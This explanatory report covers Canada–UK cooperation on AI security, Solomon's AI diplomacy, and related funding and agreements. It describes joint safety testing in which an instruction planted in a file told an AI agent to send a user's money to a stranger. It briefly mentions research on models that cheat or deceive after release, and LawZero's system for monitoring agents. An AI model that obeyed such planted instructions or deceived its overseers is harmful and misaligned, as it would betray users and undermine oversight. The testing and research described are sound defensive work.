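# The Canada–UK AI security partnership and Evan Solomon's international AI diplomacy

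## Who are the partners, and what had they agreed before 2025?

Canada and the United Kingdom have worked together on AI safety since 2024. The cooperation links two government research bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, a separate body from the American one with the same initials) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both study the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2024, the two governments also agreed to cooperate on compute, meaning the processing power, memory, storage and networking needed to train and run AI systems. They strengthened the arrangement in June 2025 and renewed it in October 2026.

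Canada and the UK are middle powers in AI. They have strong researchers and some influence over international rules, but American companies control most of the strongest models. Evan Solomon has been the Canadian minister responsible for AI since May 2025, and has also pursued AI agreements with the European Union, Germany and other governments.

### Solomon's office and priorities

Prime Minister Mark Carney created the post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025 and gave it to Solomon, a former journalist. Solomon is also responsible for a federal agency that supports economic development in southern Ontario. Like any Canadian minister, he can bring bills to cabinet and Parliament, spend money Parliament has approved and sign non-binding arrangements with foreign counterparts. He works through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED),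 the federal industry department, which also houses CAISI. He shares parts of his broad portfolio with colleagues. Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, described him as a key player in the federal AI strategy and in new laws on privacy, deepfakes, social media and online surveillance.

Solomon has explained adoption at greater length than his other priorities. In that July 2026 interview he called AI a general-use technology and argued that the government should spread access to it, as earlier governments had done with rural broadband and public broadcasting. He summed up the strategy, *AI for All*, as "trust, opportunity, and sovereign control". Sovereign AI means infrastructure and companies that a country controls, or can rely on without depending on a foreign power. For Solomon, that includes Canadian alternatives to American technology.

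The strategy's spending also favours commercialisation over safety. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported C$50 million for CAISI, C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, and funding for roughly 70 more research appointments. The safety money is substantial by Canadian standards, but less than half of what the government promised for commercialisation.

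Solomon's public emphasis on safety grew in the autumn of 2026. In September he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on the subject (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). By then he had talked to foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). By November he was calling the safety of Canadians, including their children, privacy and data, the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

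A minister can protect children's data through domestic law, but finding out whether an American company's next model can plan a cyberattack takes technical staff and access to the model. Solomon can turn to CAISI and his partners for that work.

### What the British institute does

The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its main work is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Staff test leading models before and after release, and study how to improve safeguards and keep control of systems that do not act as intended. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the most serious risks on the institute's list are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. In one exercise, researchers gave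 models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. By May 2026 they had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and the ability to award over £15 million in research grants. It also reports "pre-deployment access" to leading models, meaning its researchers can examine a system before its public release. The British AI minister Kanishka Narayan still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" in his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

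In July 2026, after the institute drew up that account, the government moved it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as part of the reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In October the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no timetable for that sum, so it cannot simply be added to the annual budget.

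The institute's access to new models is less secure than its funding. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Whatever their outcome, these cases show that early testing depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. This matters for Canada too, because the institute can't share findings on models it hasn't been able to test.

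### What the Canadian institute does

The Canadian government launched CAISI, the younger of the two institutes, in Montréal in November 2024, with C$50 million it had set aside for AI safety that April (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CAISI funds research and informs policy. It has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. A dedicated office inside ISED handles policy coordination and international work. Other organisations do much of the research, in two streams announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

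Researchers lead the first stream. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs the national AI research strategy, to fund Canadian and international experts who research AI safety. The fullest public account of the results is ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that officials wrote to help Solomon answer questions in Parliament. In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten "Catalyst" projects, which are small and high-risk, on topics such as misinformation and aligning models with human values. Two longer collaborations followed in November, one on AI-generated material entering the justice system and the other on models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million through the programme in 2025, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

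The government directs the second stream, and the National Research Council (NRC), the federal research agency, carries it out. In the same briefing, officials counted 13 projects, including work on detecting deepfakes, safe robotic automation, the risks of AI agents that act on their own, and benchmarks for testing models. CAISI also takes part in joint testing with foreign institutes. In one exercise led by Britain and Singapore, Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

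The two institutes' work overlaps only partly, most clearly on agents and evaluation methods. Several of the Canadian projects concern harms from systems already in use, such as fake evidence or biased language models, while the British institute concentrates on what the newest models might make possible.

### How far apart they are

The British institute's annual funding is nearly twelve times what CAISI originally had. CAISI's first C$50 million was for five years, an average of C$10 million a year, while the British institute's £66 million a year is about C$119 million at C$1.80 to the pound. The June 2026 strategy may have narrowed the gap, but it is unclear whether its C$50 million is in addition to the first C$50 million or over how many years Ottawa will spend it. If all of it is new and also covers five years, the British institute has about six times as much a year, not counting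 Britain's extra £120 million.

Staff numbers are harder to compare because officials counted CAISI's grants and projects in Solomon's briefing but gave no headcount. A headcount would also miss the academics and NRC scientists who do the research but don't work for the institute. Still, a network of grant holders is a poor substitute for a permanent testing team when a company offers a few weeks of access to an unreleased model.

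The most important difference is access to such models. When CAISI opened, Ottawa had not decided whether to seek to assess systems before release, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. In Solomon's briefing, officials named only one agreement with an AI developer, the Canadian company Cohere. Cohere is a natural partner for a government that wants sovereign AI, but its models are not the ones that most worry the British testers. The problem remained two years later, when Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, pointed out that the most capable models are often unreleased and urged Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into them.

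Canada therefore had a practical reason to want a British partnership, besides diplomatic friendship. Britain's gain is less obvious, though Canada has many AI researchers. The two governments described the exchange similarly in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), pairing Canadian research strengths with British expertise in testing.

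### The compute memorandum of January 2024

The first of the 2024 agreements was a memorandum of understanding, or MoU. Governments use an MoU to write down what they intend to do together without making a treaty. If one side does nothing, the other normally has no legal claim against it, and ministers cannot use an MoU to commit money that their parliaments have not approved. An MoU can give officials a reason to work on a subject, and it gives outsiders a public text to hold ministers to. Whether an MoU is legally binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title alone, so careful drafters state that intention in the text.

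Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, signed the compute MoU in Ottawa in January 2024. They named four areas of common interest, which appear in DSIT's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024):

- **Access to computing capacity.** The two sides would explore ways to give researchers and industry secure and affordable access to the compute they need, possibly together with other like-minded countries.
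- **Sustainability.** They would look for ways to reduce the environmental impact of computing infrastructure, promote energy efficiency and explore measures to cut carbon emissions.
- **Joint research.** They would examine opportunities to collaborate in fields such as climate research and biomedicine.
- **Talent.** They would share information on training and skills programmes.

The memorandum mostly calls for "exploring" and "examining", which officials could do by holding a few meetings. The ministers also wrote that they "commit" to collaborate, but they left resources and timing to later work. In the closing clause they agreed that the memorandum "holds no financial obligations and is not of a legally binding nature", so neither country owed the other any processors, funding or reserved time on a supercomputer.

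The memorandum lasts only as long as officials in both governments want it to. DSIT, the British party, lost its functions in the July 2026 reorganisation, when responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office and science went to an enlarged business department. A binding treaty would have obliged the British state regardless of which department was responsible, but because the memorandum is not binding, new officials have to decide whether to continue the work.

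On the same visit as the memorandum, the ministers also renewed a wider science and innovation partnership dating from 2017, with a joint committee to meet every two years. Britain's public research funder had put about £350 million into collaborative programmes with Canada between 2020 and 2023, according to the UK government's *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties*. Donelan also announced an exchange programme for AI safety researchers. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that arranges research placements, described it in *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program* as a joint effort with Britain's Science and Innovation Network.

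### The safety partnership of May 2024

Donelan and Champagne made the second agreement four months later, and the British government published it on 20 May 2024 as *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. It was more specific than the compute memorandum, although the ministers again announced an "intent" to collaborate. The details are in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*.

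The two governments promised to help their staff share expertise on testing and evaluating models, and to choose further research priorities together. They also promised to arrange professional exchanges and secondments, in which an employee of one institute works temporarily at the other. These exchanges and secondments may be the most useful part for a small institute, because much of the skill in testing a model is practical judgement that is hard to learn from published papers.

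A third strand was joint research, with the American institute, on "systemic AI safety". The ministers used the phrase to mean protecting the societal systems in which people are deploying AI. A researcher in this field might ask what happens to a court or a hospital when thousands of people there begin to rely on the same model, which testing the model in isolation would not show. Britain offered £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research, including work of this kind, and Champagne contributed a statement to the UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*.

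The most tangible offer was compute. The British institute would share with its Canadian counterpart its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Priority access matters because many research teams compete for time on such machines. The offer applied only to joint research. The British institute values the compute to which it has priority access at over £1.5 billion, but that figure includes a separate supercomputing programme, and Canada was to receive only a share of the institute's allocation.

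When Britain made this offer, the Canadian institute existed only as an item in the April budget, and it opened six months later. The ministers acknowledged that they would have to settle the details as Canada's plans took shape, and said they would work toward a further MoU on AI safety. Donelan left office in July 2024, after the Conservatives lost the British general election. Solomon became minister in May 2025, a year after the safety partnership and well over a year after the compute memorandum, and had no part in making either.

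## What did Canada and the UK agree in 2025 and 2026, and what has come of it?

Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025, about a month after Solomon became minister. They announced a Growth and Innovation Partnership covering AI among other subjects, from trade to nuclear fusion. The two governments signed a memorandum on digital government in December 2025 and renewed the safety partnership in October 2026. The clearest result so far is research funding. Canada contributed to a British-led fund for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and four Canadian teams received grants.

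### The June 2025 statement

In the UK government's *Joint statement* (2025), Carney and Starmer promised a "partnership agreement" between the two institutes to strengthen their existing work, and an MoU between each government and Cohere. They presented both as ways to "support our national security". Donelan and Champagne had put more weight on the science of safety a year earlier.

Neither government appears to have published the agreement between the institutes. It may exist as an internal document, or officials may have decided the statement was enough. When ministers renewed the partnership in 2026, they cited the 2024 safety partnership and the Growth and Innovation Partnership, but no separate agreement between the institutes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials settled the details that ministers left open in 2024, such as who would share test results and under what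 conditions.

The prime ministers announced no money for the institutes that day, but they announced funding for other parts of their cooperation, including C$14.8 million for biomanufacturing research and C$5.7 million over five years for a fund to help civil society groups facing digital repression.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is a loose, voluntary public agreement that leaves the government free to buy from other companies. The two sides agreed to look at how civil servants could use AI tools, and Cohere offered its latest models to researchers on government fellowships. Their work on security "may include exploring research collaborations" with the British institute.

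Canada signed its own MoU with Cohere on 19 August, mainly to bring AI into government services and support the domestic industry, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). In June, Carney and Starmer had also said that Cohere would work with CAISI and develop its plans for data centres in Canada. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments*, placed the two deals within the company's wider push for public-sector business, which had already won it a contract with Canada's cyber intelligence agency. That seems a fair reading, since both governments wanted productivity gains at least as much as help with safety.

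Carney and Starmer also set up a trade working group to explore cooperation on subjects including sovereign AI infrastructure. It was to report to them within six months, by mid-December 2025. No report appears to be public, but the prime ministers never promised to publish the findings, so the group may have reported privately. In The Logic's *Beef and cheese on the table*, the British high commissioner, Rob Tinline, described the exercise as "a step back" to decide what the two countries wanted to discuss.

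There is still little sign of joint infrastructure. The two governments later announced sovereign AI plans on the same day, but these were separate national programmes, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty*. Canada's plan was a call for applications to build a large domestic supercomputer.

### The digital government memorandum

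On 9 December 2025, during a G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal, Solomon and Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, signed an MoU on digital government and the digital economy that had little to do with AI safety. Officials are to share digital tools, designs for cloud services and lessons from using AI in public services, according to the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*. For example, a Canadian department that wants to use AI to sort applications could ask what had worked in Britain.

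The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Memorandum of Understanding* set out an earlier agreement on digital government with the British department then responsible for digital policy. The catalogue entry for Employment and Social Development Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* (2025) shows that the new agreement went through the Canadian Digital Service, a federal unit that works on online services.

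Solomon and Murray discussed AI safety in Montréal. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) contains only one commitment on AI safety, which is that the two countries would "continue to collaborate" through their institutes.

### The October 2026 renewal

Britain's interest in such partnerships grew in 2026, after its institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", including Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In September, Carney discussed AI with Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, according to HRT's *Britanija i Kanada jačaju suradnju u umjetnoj inteligenciji i obrani* (2026).

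Solomon travelled to London the next month, and the two governments announced the renewal on 13 October. Both issued the same text, which covers standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation. In Britain, the Cabinet Office published it as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The governments will work on "interoperable" standards for AI security, which would let one country recognise security practices that a company had adopted to satisfy the other. A standard might describe how a developer should protect a model from theft. The governments will also choose subjects on which they want common international standards.

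The most distinctive part of the renewal is a promise that Canada and Britain will share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have long shared intelligence. If British testers found that a model could break into a certain kind of network, they could not safely publish the method, but they could send it to Canadian officials through a secure channel. Such reports may never reach the academics who do much of CAISI's research, because sensitive material normally goes only to people with security clearance.

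Canada and the UK have promised to set up regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they pose and how to test them, but have promised only "exploring" work on staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

That is weaker than the 2024 promise on secondments in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

| | May 2024 | June 2025 | October 2026 |
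|---|---|---|---|
| **Secondments** | Promised: measures to make them easier | Not mentioned for the institutes; intelligence agencies to expand officer exchanges | To be explored |
| **Testing** | Promised: ways to share expertise | Promised only as stronger collaboration on safety and security | Promised: regular exchanges on methods. To be explored: coordinated evaluations |
| **Compute** | Promised: shared resources, including British priority access for joint research | To be explored: sovereign AI infrastructure, through the trade group | Not mentioned |
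| **Standards** | Promised: regular exchange of information | Promised for digital public infrastructure, not for AI safety | Promised: joint work on AI security standards |
| **Sensitive information** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for the institutes; intelligence agencies to work more closely | Promised: wider sharing, including through Five Eyes channels |

Canada and Britain have become more ambitious about standards and secrets but more cautious about people. The ministers did not repeat the 2024 offer of time on British supercomputers or mention any Canadian use of it. The offer may still stand, because they did not withdraw it and they described the renewal as building on the 2024 partnership. It would have been the easiest promise in that partnership for outsiders to check, because supercomputer centres can count the hours they give to each project.

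### The Alignment Project

The institutes' most substantial joint effort began six weeks after the Ottawa meeting. On 30 July 2025, Solomon announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the British institute's Alignment Project. According to the Government of Canada (2025), a coalition of governments, companies and charities had backed the project with C$29 million (£15.9 million), so Canada's share was about 3.4 per cent.

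The project offered researchers three kinds of support:

- **Grants** of up to £1 million each, for work in fields from computer science to cognitive science.
- **Compute**, in the form of up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described these as a way to run experiments that most academics could not afford.
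- **Venture capital** from private investors, for start-ups that want to sell solutions to alignment problems.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Canada's share had fallen to about 2 per cent. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those teams improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The first 60 grants followed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

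Canada's money was for Canadian researchers from the start. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, described it as "up to $1 million specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". Four projects received C$165,000 each for one year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, along with compute and expert support:

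- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for provable safety guarantees when several AI agents work together.
- Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive after its release, or whether developers need more basic safeguards.
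- Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, is creating training data from simulated particle physics. Because he knows the rules that produced the data, he can check whether a model has really learned them.
- Bei Jiang, also in Alberta, is estimating the odds of very rare failures. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts will probably see nothing wrong, yet a popular service could still produce such failures every day.

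These four grants total C$660,000, about two-thirds of Canada's pledge. CIFAR may extend them for a second year, but extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so it would need more money or have to extend only some. It is too early to judge the research because the first year runs until early 2027.

Another Canadian organisation, LawZero, won a grant in the main competition. The Montréal non-profit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The British institute did not give the size of LawZero's grant in its announcement, but if it was near the £1 million limit, Canadian researchers have received more from the fund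 than Canada put in.

In February, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund would open a second round in the summer. By August, applications were closed, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

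### Compute

The other visible follow-up came from the January 2024 compute memorandum. In November 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports computing for Canadian researchers, signed a memorandum of understanding with EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh. According to EPCC (2025), the two organisations had been talking for 18 months and planned a knowledge exchange programme for 2026.

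Staff will compare how they give researchers and companies access to machines, protect confidential data and might run data centres more sustainably. They will also work on schedulers, the software that decides which job runs on a supercomputer and when. A better scheduler can get more research out of the same machine, so the exchange could save both countries money.

The published descriptions of the MoU don't support Solomon's claim that it "unlocks world-class computing power". The British government described experts sharing ideas on how to build and run powerful computers, and EPCC mentioned no exchange of machine time, so the MoU gives Canadian researchers no direct access to more processors.

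### Joint tests and staff exchanges

The two institutes have tested models together as members of a larger group, but there appears to be no public record of a test they ran by themselves. The British institute ran two such tests with its American counterpart in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before either model was released. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list that runs to late October 2026, has no title announcing a similar test with Canada. A July 2026 entry describes a joint test with "CAISI" of the hacking skills of a model called Kimi K3, but this is probably the American CAISI, not the Canadian one.

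The larger group is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of government institutes. In a joint exercise published in February 2025, members including Canada tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network reported that members tested two models in ten languages and produced 6,000 new translated prompts.

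A later exercise, published when the network met in Vancouver in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led part. Testers gave two models tasks in nine languages, along with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent might have to post a batch of tweets and notice that one contained a password.

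Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other models marked the same attempts, so the testers could measure how often machine judges disagreed with people. That rate is useful to know because nobody can read every transcript in a large test. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods and treated the tested models' scores as secondary.

Canada had a larger role in a separate project on AI-generated content. Canada and Australia led the network's research agenda on managing the risks of this content, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the agenda among the papers for the Vancouver meeting. The project fits CAISI's existing work on deepfakes. The network is probably an efficient way for a small institute to learn, but a poor way to get early access to models, since a company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to nine governments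 at once.

None of the Canada–UK texts from 2025 and 2026 records a completed staff exchange between the institutes. The governments have been more specific about semiconductors. In December 2025, Britain put £1.16 million into a semiconductor research network with Canada, and the plans include secondments.

### Criticism and the governments' case

Much of the published criticism is about the Alignment Project's size. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* was more positive, calling the money "a meaningful addition". It estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and Transformer's main backer, had spent about $12 million on similar technical work the year before. The fund is therefore large for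 alignment research, though the field is small. Canada's contribution is modest, at 2 per cent of CAISI's original C$50 million.

Canada's opposition Conservatives have complained that Carney's foreign trips produce no concrete results, paNOW reported. The complaint was about his diplomacy in general, but it fits parts of the AI partnership, where voters have little to judge because an agreement is unpublished and a working group has issued no public report.

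The governments' best argument for the partnership is that it gives Canada access to the British institute's work. That institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Mythos before its wider release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Canada could not have got that information from its own tests. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and a standing arrangement should give Canada access before most of them. Some of the vagueness is also due to secrecy, because the two governments would not announce every warning they share through intelligence channels.

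Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the lack of other details. The governments could publish the number of secondments, the hours of shared computing time or the date of a joint test without revealing how to misuse a model. The October 2026 renewal includes no budget, deadline or reporting duty, and the "regular exchanges" have no stated frequency.

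## What has Canada agreed with the EU, Germany and other governments?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Canada signed AI agreements with the European Union, Germany, Australia, Spain and South Korea. Most are as loose as the British ones, but Canada's dealings with Europe now involve much more money. In October 2026, Canada joined a European supercomputing network and promised up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, which had agreed to merge with a German company. Canada and Germany have also promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Bengio's safety research non-profit.

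### The European Union

Canada and the EU set up a Digital Partnership in 2023 to work together on AI, cybersecurity, online platforms and other subjects. Solomon and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, chaired the partnership council's first meeting in Montréal on 8 December 2025. They then signed two MoUs, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025).

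The MoU on AI is mainly about adoption and research. The two sides intend to encourage the use of AI in important industries, do more basic research together, and share information on standards, regulation and training. The other MoU covers digital credentials, such as an electronic ID on a phone, and trust services, such as electronic signatures. If the two sides align their standards, a European bank might one day accept a Canadian's digital ID.

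Solomon and Virkkunen gave more detail in the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). To promote AI adoption, officials will hold joint workshops on fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and energy, and look at what stops small companies from using AI. The two sides also intend to collaborate on the "deployment, access and use" of large AI computing facilities, but they did not offer each other any specific amount of computing time.

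Solomon and Virkkunen were more tentative about safety. CAISI and the EU AI Office are to "deepen bilateral engagement", and may agree on more detailed cooperation later. The AI Office could be a valuable partner for Canada because it oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can legally require developers to provide information, whereas the British institute relies on their voluntary cooperation. Solomon and Virkkunen did not say whether the office could share what it learns with CAISI.

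The council also planned exploratory talks on recognising each other's conformity assessments, the checks that show a product meets legal requirements. If these talks succeed, a Canadian company might be able to have an AI-enabled medical device checked in Canada before selling it in Europe. This would save exporters money and could give some of them a reason to meet European safety rules that Canada has not adopted.

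Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, thought the EU and German agreements had substance, particularly on infrastructure and compatible rules. But he said Canada was not promising to "adopt European regulations wholesale" (Karadeglija, *Canada set to sign agreement with U.K.*, 2025). Canada announced no similar deal with the United States that week (CFJC Today, *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers’ meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals*, 2025).

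### The Montréal summit

Some of the December plans became firmer when Carney hosted EU leaders in Montréal on 29 and 30 October 2026. They launched an "Alliance for the Future" with more than twenty measures, many unrelated to AI. The most important one for AI researchers is that Canada has joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Through this public body, European governments jointly pay for and share supercomputers.

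The European supercomputer program that Canada is to join includes 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which are centres that help researchers and companies develop AI. Canadians will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Solomon called this "access to a compute power no one can build alone".

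That is a better result for Canada than any publicly known to have come from Britain's 2024 offer of supercomputer time, which was only for joint research. The European network is open to Canadian companies as well as researchers, but they will have to apply, and Canada has not announced a guaranteed share of the machines.

Canada is also planning its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. At the summit, Solomon said the government would choose early in 2027 which institution will lead the project. He told McLauchlan that the machine could eventually become part of the European network.

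The other results were also about infrastructure and trade. Canada will contribute to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed computer model of the planet that could help predict extreme weather. The two sides concluded a Digital Trade Agreement, which they had been working towards in December, and said they would take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. A direct cable would reduce that dependence, but this has little to do with the safety of AI models. In their joint statement, the leaders also promised to cooperate on the cloud services, computing power and data that AI systems need.

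### Germany and the Sovereign Technology Alliance

Solomon made his first agreement with Germany on the same day as the EU deals. He and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, announced a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance and promised to follow it with a declaration on AI. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists eight possible subjects for the declaration, including AI safety, compute, talent, industrial AI and help for businesses.

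The commercial purpose was clearer in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), where officials stressed the need to grow "commercial champions" that could compete globally. Wildberger's example was SAP, a German software company that sells AI products jointly with Cohere, according to The Logic.

The two ministers signed the declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026, during the city's annual security conference. Like an MoU, this declaration of intent mainly records plans. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) summarises them as expanding secure compute, speeding up research and commercialisation, and developing talent. Safety was no longer one of the main headings, but the ministers named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation.

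Canada and Germany also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which they and other trusted partners are to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. A government that runs its services on a foreign company's model could be in trouble if the company raised its prices or withdrew the model. Partners who share compute and buy from each other's companies would have alternatives. The two countries added a partnership on semiconductors in June, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026).

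### LawZero

LawZero quickly went from a possible partner to the largest safety project in Canada's AI diplomacy. Five days after the Munich signing, Solomon said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff.

On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced the funding at All In, an AI conference in Montréal. LawZero (2026) described it as a commitment of "up to" C$300 million. It is unclear how much each government will pay. The maximum is six times CAISI's original five-year budget and roughly six times the Alignment Project fund.

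LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to monitor AI agents and limit what they can do. For example, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk were too high.

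If this works, it could help address dangerous behaviours that testers can find but may not know how to remove. But LawZero is a research group, and funding it does not give Canada access to unreleased American models. Developers would also have to choose to use its system, or governments would have to require it.

LawZero has said it is a non-profit so that market and government pressures can't compromise its work. Taking so much public money makes government pressure harder to resist, particularly if LawZero ever wants to criticise an AI company that one of its funders supports.

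### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a leading German AI company. McLauchlan described the deal as effectively an acquisition by Cohere. The deal is between companies, but the Canadian and German governments have both treated it as part of their partnership.

Canada announced its own investment in Cohere on 29 October, as EU leaders were arriving for the Montréal summit (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The government will buy up to C$1.6 billion in shares, in stages. This is in addition to up to C$240 million that it committed to a Cohere computing project in March 2025, before Solomon took office (Government of Canada, 2025).

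Private investors are also investing in Cohere, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz. Cohere says the whole funding round could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). The German government has also announced support for Cohere's growth, but it is unclear whether this includes public money.

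In return for Canada's investment, Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada. It has also promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country by 2030. Its safety commitment is much vaguer and harder to check. Cohere will "keep working with" CAISI on the safe development and use of advanced AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The government set no minimum for tests or for access to models.

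### Australia, South Korea and Spain

Canada's most detailed AI safety agreement is with Australia. The two countries' industry departments published it in March 2026 as a *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Under it, the countries may develop tools and methods for testing AI, study safeguards for advanced systems, work on deepfakes and exchange staff between their safety institutes.

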